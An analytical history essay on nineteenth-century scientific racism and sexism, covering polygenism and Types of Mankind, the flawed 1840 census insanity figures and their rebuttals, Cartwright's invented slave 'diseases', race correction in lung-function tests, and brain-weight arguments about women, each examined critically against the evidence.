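Agassiz then compared the distribution of the races with the provinces into which naturalists divided the world, each with its own animals and plants, and found that the boundaries matched. Arctic peoples lived north of the tree line in Asia, Europe and America. Australia had its own animals and its own people, as did Africa south of the Sahara, and the Cape of Good Hope had a distinct flora and a distinct people. He argued that climate could not have caused the match, because the southern tips of Africa and America had similar climates but very different inhabitants. He concluded that the people must have originated in the same places as the animals.

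The match was weaker than he claimed. He set the white race aside because it had migrated, although it was the most widespread race and lived in many provinces. He also insisted that all Native Americans south of the Arctic were a single race, while stressing how much animals differ between temperate and tropical regions. The American case therefore supported his argument that climate did not produce races, but weakened his argument that races matched animal provinces. The comparison also assumed that animals had been created where they now lived, but if animals could spread and change, people could have done the same.

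In May 1853 Scientific American's *Unity of the Human Race* reported on new lectures Agassiz had given in Charleston. He now held that every great nation had been created separately. As evidence, he argued that Sanskrit, Persian, Greek, Latin and German had been distinct as far back as records went, so none of them had grown out of a common source. The magazine judged these arguments "not very strong" and praised a book on the unity of the human race by Thomas Smyth, a Charleston minister.

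The article reached a sound verdict for poor reasons. It objected that all historical knowledge of languages dates from after the confusion of tongues at Babel, and it treated the legend that the Romans descended from the Trojans as probably true. It could have cited comparative linguists, who had shown from shared grammar that the languages on Agassiz's list came from one lost ancestor. It could also have cited Agassiz's own doubt, in 1850, that languages could settle the question either way. One unsigned article cannot establish the opinion of the scientific press, but it shows that a popular American science magazine would print the claim that the country's most famous naturalist had argued badly.

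### *Types of Mankind*

Nott and Gliddon gathered the polygenist case into one large volume, *Types of Mankind*, in 1854. It opens with a portrait of Morton, a dedication to his memory and a memoir of him by Henry Patterson, a Philadelphia professor of medicine. Agassiz wrote an essay on the natural provinces of the animal world, with a coloured chart and a map, and the physician William Usher also contributed. Nott wrote most of the first part, on the distribution of animals and races, hybrids, ancient Egypt and comparative anatomy. Gliddon filled much of the rest with a study of the tenth chapter of Genesis, which lists the descendants of Noah. He concluded that all of them had been white and that the Bible therefore left out the other races.

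The book had 738 pages and 360 woodcuts. Its publishers sold it to subscribers, who got the added material at the original price, and printed a second edition within the year. It had gone through nine editions by 1900. Theories of Race calls it the text most responsible for persuading the general public to see race as a scientific matter, and says Agassiz's essay was crucial to its standing among scientists.

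The argument relied less on measurement than readers might have expected. Sommer (2024), in *Prichard's Third Edition of Researches (1836–47)*, calls the volume "rather confused" and finds that it added little to Morton's physical anthropology. Most of its pictures reproduce works of art. Morton had measured skulls with pepper seed and lead shot, but Nott set drawings of skulls side by side and told readers that such types "speak for themselves". He said an anatomist no more needed long comparisons to tell them apart than a schoolboy did to tell turkeys from peacocks.

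### Three claims with different support

*Types of Mankind* combined three claims: that the races had separate origins, that white people were superior in ability, and that Black people were fit for slavery. Experts did not support the three equally. Nobody polled them, so any estimate of their support has to rest on what they published and what they reported about one another.

The theory that races had separate origins was probably a minority view among naturalists in 1850, but it was gaining ground in the United States. Agassiz complained that the principle was "so generally opposed". James Cowles Prichard, the leading British ethnologist, had just completed five volumes defending a single human species. Thomas Verner Moore's review *Unity of the Human Race* opens with a list of recent books that includes works by Prichard, Smyth and Bachman and a study of languages, all arguing for unity.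 Theologians wrote some of these, so the length of the list overstates the scientific support. Opposition continued into 1862, when Thompson wrote in *Quatrefages and Godron in Reply to Agassiz* that Agassiz had "startled both the religious and the scientific world", and reported two French naturalists' replies to him. By 1855 it would have been fair to say that the experts disagreed, with monogenism still the more common view.

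Belief in white superiority had far wider support than belief in separate species, because many monogenists shared it. Cuvier believed in a single human species and still described Africans as barbarous. Arthur de Gobineau, the French writer whose *Essay on the Inequality of Human Races* became the century's most notorious statement of racial hierarchy, was also a monogenist. Nott supervised an American translation of Gobineau in 1856, added fifty pages that updated Morton's skull measurements, and criticized Gobineau for holding to a common origin. Some experts dissented. Tiedemann had argued from his own skull measurements that the races had equal minds. Prichard denied that cranial capacity differed consistently between races or that Africans were closer to apes, and he based his case for one species on the unity of the human mind. These dissenters were eminent but few, and most credentialed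 experts who wrote on race around 1850 probably took some form of hierarchy for granted.

Even people who agreed about the racial hierarchy disagreed about whether it made some races fit for slavery, and much of that question was moral and could not be settled by measurement. Nott used his introduction to attack abolitionists' arguments, and he boasted that Morton's books had helped an American Secretary of State defend slavery in a dispute with Britain over Texas. Agassiz disclaimed any connection with politics, but his essay ends by calling it "mock-philanthropy" to assume that all races have the same powers, and it advises against treating the coloured races "on terms of equality". Theories of Race reports that he supported political equality for Black people, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

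People at the time often treated the three claims as one. In *Examination of Some Reasonings Against the Unity of Mankind*, written during the Civil War, Hodge argued that the new doctrines of perpetual slavery rested "at bottom" on the claim that races were separate species, and that the question of slavery must eventually become a question of natural history. On this view, refuting Morton would remove the basis for those doctrines.

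Bachman's life is evidence against Hodge's view. Bachman was right that humans are one species, and the South Carolina Encyclopedia credits him with a sound scientific case. But he also believed in white superiority, condoned slavery and kept slaves. His church in Charleston recruited Black members and taught their children in a segregated Sunday school. In December 1860 he gave the opening prayer at the convention where South Carolina voted to leave the Union.

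Bachman was badly wrong to think the races unequal, but this belief did not contradict his view that they were one species. A farmer can believe that all sheep share one ancestor and still prize one breed above another. Separate origins would not have proved inequality either, since Agassiz thought that some trout populations had been created separately and were nonetheless identical. Both sides ranked the races on other evidence, chiefly skull sizes and a hostile reading of African history, which Bachman's proof about hybrids did not address. Someone who asked a first-rate naturalist in 1855 whether the races were equal could therefore have learned, correctly, that they were one species and still had no answer to her question.

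### After Darwin

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) rejected the assumption, shared by Morton and Bachman, that God had created each species separately and fixed its nature. If species slowly change and branch, a variety may be an early stage of a new species, no sharp line divides the two, and fertility between groups is a matter of degree. Charles Lyell's *Antiquity of Man* (1863) helped persuade scientists that people had existed for far longer than 6,000 years, which undid Nott's argument because it depended on the old chronology. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin predicted that the dispute between monogenists and polygenists would quietly disappear once people accepted evolution.

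*Chronology*, a timeline on the blog Until Darwin, reports that as early as 1860 Nott admitted Darwin had refuted polygenism, and consoled himself that Darwin's theory was "a capital dig at the parsons". Agassiz opposed evolution until he died in 1873.

Belief in a racial hierarchy did not depend on separate creations, so it survived the acceptance of common descent. Darwin, who argued for common descent, still wrote of lower and higher races in *The Descent of Man*. Writers who had once explained inequality by separate creation could now explain it by unequal evolution, using the same skulls as evidence. Keel finds that doctors and physical anthropologists in the early twentieth century were still asking the American polygenists' questions about fixed differences between races.

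Anténor Firmin, a Haitian lawyer living in Paris, attacked the racial hierarchy in 1885. The year before, he had joined the city's Anthropological Society, where colleagues regarded his inferiority as an established fact. The title of his book, *De l'égalité des races humaines* ("On the Equality of the Human Races"), reverses Gobineau's. Firmin examined the published skull measurements and argued that they put the races in no consistent order, so the ranking must have come from the anthropologists. He rejected Morton's claim that the ancient Egyptians had been white, and counted their civilisation as an African achievement. He also pointed to Haiti, where the descendants of enslaved people had become physicians, jurists and poets within a few generations. Bachman had argued for one species without challenging the ranking, but Firmin treated equality as a separate claim that needed its own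 evidence. He concluded that all races have the same abilities, though most anthropologists ignored the book.

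## Medical claims about Black patients and the 1840 insanity figures

Studies of skulls and hybrids gave the experts only indirect evidence about the mind. The federal census of 1840 seemed to offer better evidence because it was the first to include a count of living people classed as "insane and idiots". The two groups were counted as a single class, and Congress told the marshals to record them by colour as they went from house to house.

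The printed totals gave one such person for every 144 Black residents of the free states and one for every 1,558 in the slave states. By these figures, the rate among Black people was about eleven times as high in the free states. The rates among white people were similar in the two regions, at about 1 in 995 in the free states and 1 in 945 in the slave states. The Library of Virginia (2020) describes a June 1843 article in the *Southern Literary Messenger*, a Richmond magazine, that used the figures to argue that slaves were "the happiest class on this continent". Medical journals and asylum reports also printed the figures.

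### Jarvis and the town returns

Edward Jarvis had a Harvard medical degree and treated mentally ill patients in his home near Boston, according to the National Library of Medicine. In *Insanity among the Coloured Population of the Free States* (1844), he called the 1840 insanity figures "contrary to common experience". According to those figures, one in fourteen Black people in Maine was insane, and the rate among Black people in New Jersey was more than twice that in neighbouring Delaware. He wrote that only a document with "all the authority of the national government" could have won such numbers "the least credence" in the free states.

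Jarvis did not argue about what slavery does to the mind. He went back to the town returns and compared two columns, the number of Black residents and the number of Black insane. For Worcester, Massachusetts, the census listed 133 insane Black people living at public expense. Jarvis knew who they were: the white patients of the state hospital. Without them the Massachusetts total falls from 200 to 67, and the proportion from 1 in 43 to 1 in 129. He then made the same comparison for every town, city and county in the country. These are a few of the entries that he and two colleagues later sent to Congress:

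| Town | Black residents | Black insane |
|---|---|---|
| Worcester, Massachusetts | 151 | 133 |
| Plympton, Massachusetts | 2 | 4 |
| Limerick, Maine | 0 | 4 |
| Scarborough, Maine | 0 | 6 |
| Shelby, New York | 1 | 7 |
| Stafford, New Jersey | 1 | 7 |

The census entry for Worcester was plainly absurd. It listed 133 of the town's 151 Black residents as insane, but 36 of the 151 were under ten, so at least 18 of those listed would have been young children. A patient reader of the printed census volumes could have found most of these errors without medical training.

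Some physicians in the slave states accepted the correction at once. In February 1844 a medical journal in Louisville, Kentucky, printed *Jarvis on Insanity*, which went through his examples and called the census a "queer document".

### The two memorials

Secretary of State John C. Calhoun, whose department had published the census, still cited the figures in a letter to the British minister, Richard Pakenham, on 18 April 1844. Pakenham's government hoped to see slavery end in Texas. Calhoun wrote that the condition of Black people had worsened wherever states had freed their slaves. He put the deaf, blind and insane together at one in 96 of the Black population of those states, or one in six with paupers and prisoners included. For Maine, he put the deaf, blind and insane at one in twelve.

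James McCune Smith, a Glasgow-trained physician, answered within weeks on behalf of a meeting of Black New Yorkers. In his memorial, reprinted as *Protest Against Racism*, he subtracted erroneous cases from the census count. The census listed 186 insane Black people in northern towns with no Black residents. Including towns that listed more insane Black people than Black residents raised the surplus to 213. He added the 133 at Worcester and subtracted the sum, 346, from the census total of 1,199. That left 853, or about one in 200.

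He thought even this was far too high, because subtraction removed only the impossible entries and left every mistake that looked plausible. So he looked for counts from outside the census. The physician of Maine's asylum said the state had fewer than five insane Black people, while the census listed 94. New York's public asylum held 17 Black patients, about one for every thousand Black residents of the county. The New York figure is a minimum, because an asylum's count misses people whose families keep them at home, but the Maine estimate covered the whole state.

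His evidence that freedom improved health was more mixed. He pointed out that 22.68 per cent of free Black northerners were over 36, against 15.49 per cent of slaves. That comparison proves little, since a population with more births has a smaller share of older people, and he had just said that the slave population was growing faster. The death rates he gave were better evidence. In 1820 one Black resident in 17 died in Philadelphia and one in 21 in New York, and by 1843 the figure was one in 40 in both cities.

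The American Statistical Association sent its own memorial that winter. Five men had founded the Association in 1839 because they feared that the methods planned for the 1840 census were out of date. Jarvis and two other members now read the marshals' handwritten returns in Boston and compared them with the printed volumes. The American Statistical Association memorial traces mistakes to every stage of the work:

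- Worcester's deputy marshal listed 133 insane Black paupers in the household of the hospital's superintendent, and on another page recorded no Black people there.
- In Pepperell a marshal found fifteen white patients, and a clerk who condensed the returns made all fifteen Black. The printed edition put them right again.
- The handwritten returns had insane Black people in 29 Massachusetts towns, and one printed edition had them in 35.

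Members of the Massachusetts Medical Society questioned almost every household in the state that supposedly had an insane, blind or deaf Black person. Nearly all replied that they had no such person, and most said they had a white patient whom the census marshal had left out.

The census also made errors unrelated to race. In some towns it counted more pupils educated at public expense than pupils in total. It found 796 people working in commerce in Troy, New York, and only 35 in Albany. It also missed many white patients. In New Jersey, for example, it reported 442, while the state government counted 701. The committee thought it "far better to have had no census at all" and asked Congress to correct this one or disown it.

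### Why the errors did not cancel out

Calhoun first replied that nobody had found "gross or material errors". When Congress persisted, he gave the inquiry to William Weaver, who had run the 1840 census and whose household included eight slaves. According to the Library of Virginia's summary of his January 1845 report, Weaver conceded the error at Worcester. Of 79 places reported to have more insane Black people than Black residents, he found that Jarvis had misread eleven, and he attributed most of the others to "wanderers and vagrants, without local habitation". But a marshal who listed a vagrant as insane should also have counted him as an inhabitant.

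Weaver's general defence was that errors were "as likely to be on one side as on the other" and would roughly balance. They would not balance where one group was much smaller than the other. If clerks everywhere had put 5 per cent of the white insane in the Black column, they would have moved 27 of Maine's 537. Those errors alone would have made one in 50 of Maine's 1,355 Black residents appear insane. In Georgia, clerks would have moved about 15 of 294 into a Black population of 283,697, or one in 19,000. The same error rate would therefore have made insanity appear far more common among Black people in Maine than in Georgia. Errors in the other direction could not have offset this, because Maine had so few Black patients to misplace.

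The *Charleston Mercury* announced that Weaver had "utterly demolished" the critics. John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in Congress, spoke of "atrocious misrepresentations" and chaired a House committee on the errors from December 1844. According to *History and Growth of the United States Census*, committees in both houses admitted the errors but did nothing to correct them. Congress did reform the 1850 census. Its planners consulted Jarvis, and the marshals' assistants had to record every free person by name and read the entries back to the household.

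In 1853 Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, accused the government of deliberately falsifying the returns. The confusion over schools and shopkeepers suggests that the original mistakes were careless. Calhoun's refusal to correct them after two detailed memorials is harder to excuse.

### Physicians who kept the conclusion

Some medical writers acknowledged errors in the 1840 figures but still accepted the conclusion drawn from them. *Observations on Insanity, and Its Treatment in Private Practice* corrected "the report of Massachusetts" but reported one insane Black person in every 163 in the free states, against one in 1,557 in the slave states. It treated this as remarkable evidence of freedom's effect on the mind. The figure of one in 163 results from removing Worcester's 133 patients and leaving every other impossible entry in place. The paper also claimed that breaking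 up families by sale would fill the asylums if it happened to people of "cultivated feeling".

The 1850 census should have ended the matter, because it did not show insanity to be more common among free Black people than among white people. *Ratio of Deaths, Insanity, Blindness, Etc*, which a medical journal printed in March 1853, gave one insane person for every 1,280 white people and one for every 1,338 free Black people. The new census counted "idiots" separately, so its figures can't be compared directly with those of 1840. In Maine, the 1840 census listed 94 Black residents as insane or "idiots", and the 1850 census listed five as insane.

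In 1850, one in 9,799 slaves was recorded as insane. Dunglison, in *Statistics of Insanity in the United States* (1860), thought it natural that a "happy slave" without worries should keep his reason. More likely, owners, who presumably answered the marshals' questions, seldom reported slaves as insane if they could still work. Dunglison also quotes George Tucker, a professor who accepted that the 1840 figures were exaggerated but could not believe that errors alone would rise so steadily from Georgia to Maine. The arithmetic of misplaced white patients shows that errors could produce this pattern.

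Dunglison corrected a French medical treatise of 1857 that had relied on figures published in 1844 by Josiah Nott, the Alabama polygenist, to suggest that Black people went mad in enormous numbers in temperate climates. *Remarkable Facts Relating to Insanity in the United States*, published in a medical journal in 1884, revived the argument with data from the 1880 census. It cited insanity rates of 1 in 540 for Black northerners and 1 in 1,235 for Black southerners, and treated the difference as evidence against emancipation.

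### Cartwright's diseases

Samuel Cartwright, a New Orleans physician, went further and classed the wish for freedom itself as a disease. In 1851 he reported to the Medical Association of Louisiana as chairman of its committee on the diseases and physical peculiarities of Black people. According to Haller's *The Negro and the Southern Physician*, the theory behind the report was that Black people had brains about a ninth smaller than white people's and took in less oxygen, which left their blood too poor to stimulate the mind. Cartwright argued that slavery improved their intelligence because hard work under a white master made them breathe deeply.

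In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* (1851), Cartwright described running away as a disease, which he named drapetomania, from the Greek words for "runaway slave" and "madness". He called it "as much a disease of the mind as any other species of mental alienation", but nothing in his description distinguishes a sick man from one who wanted to be free. He thought masters brought it on by treating slaves as equals or by treating them cruelly. To prevent it he recommended good food, separate family houses and a fire at night, with whipping for any slave who grew sulky "without cause". His evidence was what he had seen of masters near the Pennsylvania border and his reading of a name in the Bible as "submissive knee-bender".

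The companion disorder was dysaesthesia aethiopica, which overseers called "rascality". Cartwright claimed that its victims broke tools, damaged crops, slept by day and seemed not to feel punishment, and that it left visible marks on the body. Haller's account mentions dry, thick skin and a sluggish liver. Cartwright's cure was to wash the patient, oil the skin, slap the oil in with a leather strap and then set him to hard work in the open air. Cartwright knew that northern physicians blamed such behaviour on slavery. He replied that the disease was worst among people who had never been slaves, but he had already decided that nearly every free Black person without a white guardian suffered from it.

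Cartwright also made a claim about Black people's lungs, which lasted much longer than the diseases he described. Thomas Jefferson had already guessed at a "difference of structure in the pulmonary apparatus" around 1780, according to *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice*. Cartwright had a spirometer, which measures how much air a person can breathe out. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, he used data showing Black people's lung function as 20 per cent lower than white people's on average, and concluded that nature had fitted Black people for slavery.

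Later writers gave Cartwright better credentials than he had. He took his degree in 1823 at Transylvania University in Kentucky, but Shattuck wrote in *Memoir of Dr. S. A. Cartwright* (1873) that he studied under Benjamin Rush, the most famous doctor of the early republic, and graduated from the University of Pennsylvania. That university has no record of him, and Rush died in 1813, too early to have taught him on the usual chronology. Myers, in *Drapetomania* (2014), called him "Professor of Negro Diseases" at the University of Louisiana, but he never belonged to its faculty. He proposed that southern schools create a chair in the diseases of Black people, but no school is known to have done so.

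Even without the invented honours, Cartwright was prominent. *Dr. Samuel A. Cartwright*, an 1852 notice in a medical journal, ranks him among "the most eminent physicians of the South", largely for old papers on bilious fever. It also reports that his racial theory had drawn "a swarm of critics", some of them in the Deep South, where he might have expected support. It predicts that the theory will win little favour.

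Haller's survey of the southern journals supports that prediction. One surgeon agreed with Cartwright and claimed that Africans shed their hair once a year, but most of the articles disputed Cartwright's evidence. An anonymous physician in the *Charleston Medical Journal and Review* wrote that the alleged differences in blood, muscle and nerve came from an "imaginative brain" and not from dissection. He added that Americans had imported slaves for money and that science should not be used to make excuses. The journal's editor called this a "complete refutation" of Cartwright, but then defended slavery against the physician's criticism.

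Northerners mocked the diseases. *Dr. Cartwright on “Drapetomania”*, an editorial of December 1854, says with mock seriousness that the patients always travel parallel to the compass needle and recover on reaching Canada. It also invents a related disease of schoolboys, *Effugium discipulorum*, which is likewise treated by whipping.

A 2014 conference paper, *Running away from Drapetomania*, warns against dismissing Cartwright as a quack, because he used the newest methods of pathological anatomy and medical statistics and influenced southern ideas about race. He could be influential even though colleagues scorned him, because physicians could respect his work on fevers while laughing at the diseases he proposed. Many of them also shared the belief about Black bodies that he had started from.

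### What medical schools taught

That belief was routine teaching in both the North and the South. Willoughby, in *Professors of racial medicine* (2024), shows that Joseph Leidy, professor of anatomy at the University of Pennsylvania, taught racial differences in skull and brain as ordinary facts of anatomy. At Harvard, Oliver Wendell Holmes, the dean who had admitted Martin Delany, ordered enlarged pictures from a polygenist's book for his yearly lectures on race. Daniel Drake of Louisville believed in a single human origin and wanted slavery to end through emigration to Liberia, but he still taught that Black people's constitutions suited them to hot climates and that the North would ruin their health. Willoughby finds a "broad consensus" on race, health and environment despite the dispute over origins. American schools produced more than 17,000 doctors in the 1850s.

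A physician could reject drapetomania and still accept most of the racial assumptions behind it. In 1855, A. P. Merrill of Memphis doubted that Black people had a distinct class of diseases and thought the same diseases affected the two races in different degrees. He also thought Black people would need many thousands of years to reach the white man's present position. Haller concludes that few physicians, if any, believed Black people could equal white Americans in body and mind.

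The consensus gave doctors little help with treatment. Some argued that Black patients had duller nerves and needed larger doses, while others argued that their lower place in nature called for smaller ones. The same literature also included observations that pointed to ordinary causes. Many physicians attributed the habit of eating clay to the African mind, but an 1849 medical report suggested that slaves craved it because they lived on salt pork, corn bread and molasses. Another physician blamed "Negro consumption", a supposedly racial wasting disease, on badly ventilated cabins. In 1854 John Hicks of North Carolina thought it much like the tuberculosis of white patients.

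### Race in the lung test

John Hutchinson of London, who invented the spirometer, had used it to show how lung capacity rises with height. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* traces the invention to racist motives, but *Clinical Algorithms* dates its racial use to Cartwright and other Americans, after Hutchinson. Later researchers kept finding lower average readings in Black people and explained them by inborn differences. As with Morton's skulls, the measurements could be accurate even though the researchers had only assumed the cause.

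That explanation became part of the lung function test. A laboratory predicts a healthy reading from a patient's age, height and sex, then compares the patient's result with it. Hughes, in *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports* (2024), recalls that for many years laboratories could choose to lower the prediction by 10 to 15 per cent for patients of African or Asian ancestry. If the prediction is 4 litres, a result of 3.2 litres is 80 per cent of it. Lowering the prediction by 15 per cent because the patient is Black makes it 3.4 litres, and the same result becomes 94 per cent. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international project, issued separate equations for different racial groups, which had a similar effect.

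The adjustment makes sense only if the lower readings are harmless, in which case a low reading should carry less risk for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same reading. *Lung Function Trajectory* cites studies in which low lung function instead had similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race, and in which adjusting for race did not improve the prediction of illness or of complications after surgery. Evidence about the cause of the lower readings also counts against the idea that they are harmless. One old explanation was that Black people have shorter trunks for their height, but *Race-specific spirometry equations may overestimate asthma control in Black children and adolescents* reports that differences in body proportions did not explain the gap, and that researchers had not properly accounted for pollution, poverty and other living conditions.

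The race-specific equations also made chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a progressive narrowing of the airways, look milder than it was in Black adults. Doctors who relied on them could overlook emphysema or start treatment late.

In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society, the main professional body for US lung specialists, recommended replacing the race-adjusted equations with race-neutral ones. These make the same prediction regardless of a patient's race, so more Black patients fall below the normal range. That can lead to earlier treatment, though it might also make a surgeon more reluctant to operate. The new equations no longer treat the difference in average readings between races as healthy, but they do not explain why it exists.

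Practice did not change everywhere at once. Hughes called the Society's statement timely "in spite of some disagreement", and repeated advice from his own textbook that a laboratory should note a patient's ethnic origin without adjusting the numbers. In September 2024, Sporn, Conner and colleagues at a veterans' hospital in Chicago were still arguing for race-neutral norms in *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now*.

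## Medical theories that women were unfit for study and public life

Around 1850, physicians usually explained women's minds by starting from the ovaries and the womb. They taught that these organs governed a woman's nerves and, through them, her moods, her judgement and the work she was fit for. Anatomists made a separate argument based on the weight of the brain.

### The ovary and the nerves

Charles Meigs taught obstetrics and the diseases of women at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia. In *Lecture on Some of the Distinctive Characteristics of the Female* (1847), he told his class that a woman's "ovary is her sex". He argued that because only the ovary makes eggs, and every species depends on eggs, the ovary must have a large influence on the whole woman. He believed that women's organs acted on "the heart, the mind, and the very soul", and that the ovary could at times become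 a "disturbing radiator" in the body.

Reflex action seemed to explain how an organ in the pelvis could disturb the mind. In the 1830s physiologists showed that a touch on the skin can make a muscle contract by way of the spinal cord, without an act of will. Many doctors extended the idea to disease. They supposed that an inflamed or overactive ovary irritated its nerves and that the irritation travelled to the spinal cord and brain, causing headaches, fits or low spirits in a woman whose brain was healthy. Meigs attributed hysteria to "a reproductive irritation". The theory was hard to refute because a doctor could trace almost any complaint to the pelvis, and if he found nothing wrong with the ovary he could still call it irritable.

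Meigs's *Females and Their Diseases* (1848) is a textbook in the form of letters to his class, and a later edition includes most of the lecture. In it he adds that the female organs need a more complex nerve supply than the male ones and draw more on the nerve centres, because their condition is always changing with menstruation and pregnancy. He infers that women are physically weak and have to rely on men. But he writes that boys and girls are alike in body and character until puberty, and that old men and old women grow alike again. If so, the ovaries were no reason to teach young girls less than boys or to keep a woman of sixty out of a profession, though Meigs drew neither conclusion.

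In London, Edward Tilt specialised in menstruation and wrote *On Diseases of Menstruation and Ovarian Inflammation* (1850). The New York physician Mary Putnam Jacobi quotes an 1851 edition in *The Question of Rest for Women During Menstruation* (1877). Tilt called menstruation a "natural infirmity" that affects women for about seven of their thirty reproductive years. That is six and a half days in every 28. Hirt, a German writer Jacobi also quotes, allowed only three to five days a month. Tilt counted every day of bleeding as a day of infirmity, whether or not the woman felt ill.

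### From the body to the home

Meigs moved from the ovary to women's place in society in a single lecture. He thought women unsuited to legislatures, command, navigation and astronomy, and concluded, "Home is her place". Little of his evidence was medical. He compared two ancient statues, the Venus de' Medici and the Apollo Belvedere, whose proportions had been chosen by sculptors, and remarked that the Venus had a head "almost too small for intellect but just big enough for love".

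As further evidence, he noted that no woman had written an *Iliad* or Newton's *Principia*. He called women who had governed or written powerfully exceptions, so no able woman could count against his rule. He found something "questionable" in the nature of Elizabeth I and credited the French writer Madame de Staël with "male powers". He conceded that custom and politics still kept women "in bonds", but did not consider that this might explain why they had not written such books.

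His students liked the lecture enough to hold a special meeting and ask for the text, which they published themselves. Their committee included men from both slave and free states.

### What physicians had to go on

Most of the evidence for these theories came from doctors' own patients. A specialist in women's diseases mainly saw women who were ill, so he could easily overestimate how much illness menstruation caused. To show that menstruation made women unfit for study, he needed to compare healthy women at different times of the month, or women who rested with women who kept working.

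In the 1840s, the French physician Alexandre Brierre de Boismont asked women about their periods. According to Jacobi, who found his figures "frequently quoted", 278 of the 360 women he asked had some pain, although for some it was very slight. A doctor who thought menstruation an illness could cite that figure. But of the 223 women who answered his question about general effects on health and spirits, 181 noticed no change. About a fifth described a time of suffering, mostly nervous or emotional. Brierre de Boismont did not test anyone's ability to work or think.

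Physicians also disagreed about what menstruation was. In 1805 the French physician Roussel described it as relief from the overeating of civilised life. A much older theory held that women produced more blood than they needed, so that they could feed a child in the womb, and shed the surplus when they were not pregnant. This made menstruation a sign of plentiful nourishment and gave no obvious support to the idea that it was a monthly illness.

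Some medical writers attacked the ovarian and uterine theories. In January 1849 a leading British medical review ridiculed Meigs's doctrine that the tissue of the ovary was sex itself, and he replied that he had it from the highest authorities. The English doctor Robert Brudenell Carter argued in 1853 that hysteria came from strong emotions, often ones the patient had to hide. In 1859 the Paris physician Pierre Briquet, who had studied 430 patients, placed hysteria in the brain and reported that men had it too, though far less often. These writers disputed the link between the womb and the mind, which is different from arguing that women should enter the professions. But some physicians did reject women's exclusion in practice, and from 1850 male doctors taught women at the Female Medical College of Pennsylvania, in Meigs's city.

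By 1855, a reader could have found respected doctors on both sides of the ovarian theory. Many more doctors seem to have believed that women's bodies suited them mainly to home life, but they had no comparison of working and resting women to justify that belief.

In *Enfranchisement of Women* (1851), Harriet Taylor Mill, an English writer on women's rights, answered the social argument without relying on physiology. The essay appeared in the prestigious *Westminster Review* and drew on newspaper reports of the American women's rights conventions. She denied that one part of humanity could decide the "proper sphere" of another, and argued that nobody could know what women could do until they were free to choose. This answered Meigs's point about the *Principia*, because women who could not attend a university had never had a fair chance to write such a work. She also rejected the idea that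 women must be mothers or nothing.

Taylor Mill also warned supporters of the movement against praising women as morally special. She wanted equal rights, "not a position apart, a sort of sentimental priesthood". In his lecture, Meigs used such praise as a reason to keep women at home. He credited them with civilising the world and called the "household altar" a woman's place of worship.

In lectures on girls' physical education in 1852, the physician Elizabeth Blackwell traced much of their poor health to the way they lived, including too little exercise. If she was right, weakness in young women was a reason to change their upbringing, and doctors could not treat it as proof that the female body was weak by nature. She offered no survey to test this, and no woman physician published one until the 1870s.

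### Brain weight

Anatomists around 1850 had several sets of brain weights, all of which put the male average higher, though by different amounts. Lee and Pearson (1901), in *Data for the Problem of Evolution in Man*, report that the figures of two British physicians, Reid and Peacock, made men's brains about 12 per cent heavier than women's, while two others, Clendinning and Sims, found a considerably smaller difference. The brains often came from people who had died after long illness. According to *Contributions towards Determining the Weight of the Brain in Different Races*, a large share of Peacock's cases had died of tuberculosis, and a wasting disease can greatly change the weight of a brain.

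Paul Broca, the French surgeon who founded the Anthropological Society of Paris, produced the best-known figures. According to Gould (1980), in *Women’s Brains*, Broca drew on autopsies he had performed himself in four Paris hospitals:

| Group | Brains | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 292 | 1,325 grams |
| Women | 140 | 1,144 grams |

Broca found that men's brains weighed on average 181 grams more than women's, a difference of 14 per cent of the male average. To infer from this that women were less intelligent, he had to assume that a heavier brain meant greater intelligence and that body size did not explain the whole difference. The Heidelberg anatomist Tiedemann had already suggested that women's brains were smaller because their bodies were. In 1861 Broca accepted this only in part. He argued that body size could not explain everything because women were, on average, a little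 less intelligent than men, which was the conclusion the brain weights were meant to support.

Broca could have estimated the effect of body size from his own records. The simplest method is to divide brain weight by body weight. If his men weighed 65 kilograms on average, women averaging 56 kilograms would have had the same ratio, about 1 to 49, and lighter women would have had a higher one. However, this method favours small bodies and would rank some small birds above people.

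Comparing the brains of men and women of the same height is fairer. Gould used Broca's data to estimate what the women's brains would have weighed at the men's average height and age. He included age because brains shrink as people get older, and the women were older than the men. The difference fell from 181 grams to 113. Height is only a rough measure of body size, so body size may also account for some of the remaining 113 grams. The correction did not address Broca's other assumption, that heavier brains made people more intelligent.

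Specialists who measured brains did not all agree at the time that brain size indicated intelligence. Gould's *Measuring Heads* describes a paper that Broca's colleague, the anatomist Louis Pierre Gratiolet, read to the Paris society, in which he argued that brain size had no bearing on intelligence.

### Alice Lee's test

Forty years later Alice Lee, a mathematician at University College London, checked whether people with larger skulls were in fact more able. The statistician Karl Pearson edited her work for publication but described the inferences as substantially hers. She worked out a formula for estimating the cranial capacity of living people, in cubic centimetres, from the length (L), breadth (B) and height (H) of the head in millimetres. For men it was:

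capacity = 0.000337 × (L − 11) × (B − 11) × (H − 11) + 406

Subtracting 11 millimetres allows for skin and other tissue. Pearson's own head measured 191 by 150 by 135 millimetres. The formula gives a volume of 1,452 cubic centimetres, which put him in the lower half of his college's list. The formula for women was similar but used different constants.

Lee applied the formulas to three groups. One was made up of anatomists who had been measured at a meeting in Dublin in 1898, and she and her colleagues measured the other two.

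| Group | People | Average capacity (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomists | 35 | 1,537 |
| University College London staff | 25 | 1,511 |
| Women students at Bedford College, London | 30 | 1,390 |

The eighteen anatomists with the largest skulls averaged 1,601 cubic centimetres and the other seventeen 1,468. Lee thought it would take "a bold man" to call the first group cleverer, because several of the most capable men were near the bottom. Julius Kollmann, whom she considered one of the ablest anthropologists alive, had the smallest skull. She also sorted the thirty students into clever, medium and dull from her experience of their work, then by skull size, and found no match between the two. The largest student skull, at 1,647 cubic centimetres, was larger than those of all the University College men and all but three of the anatomists.

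Sir William Turner of Edinburgh, one of the anatomists, took his ranking of twenty-eighth out of thirty-five badly. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, he was an examiner of the thesis on which the paper was based, and he attacked its quality and originality. The university asked the scientist Francis Galton to settle the matter before it awarded Lee her doctorate in 1901.

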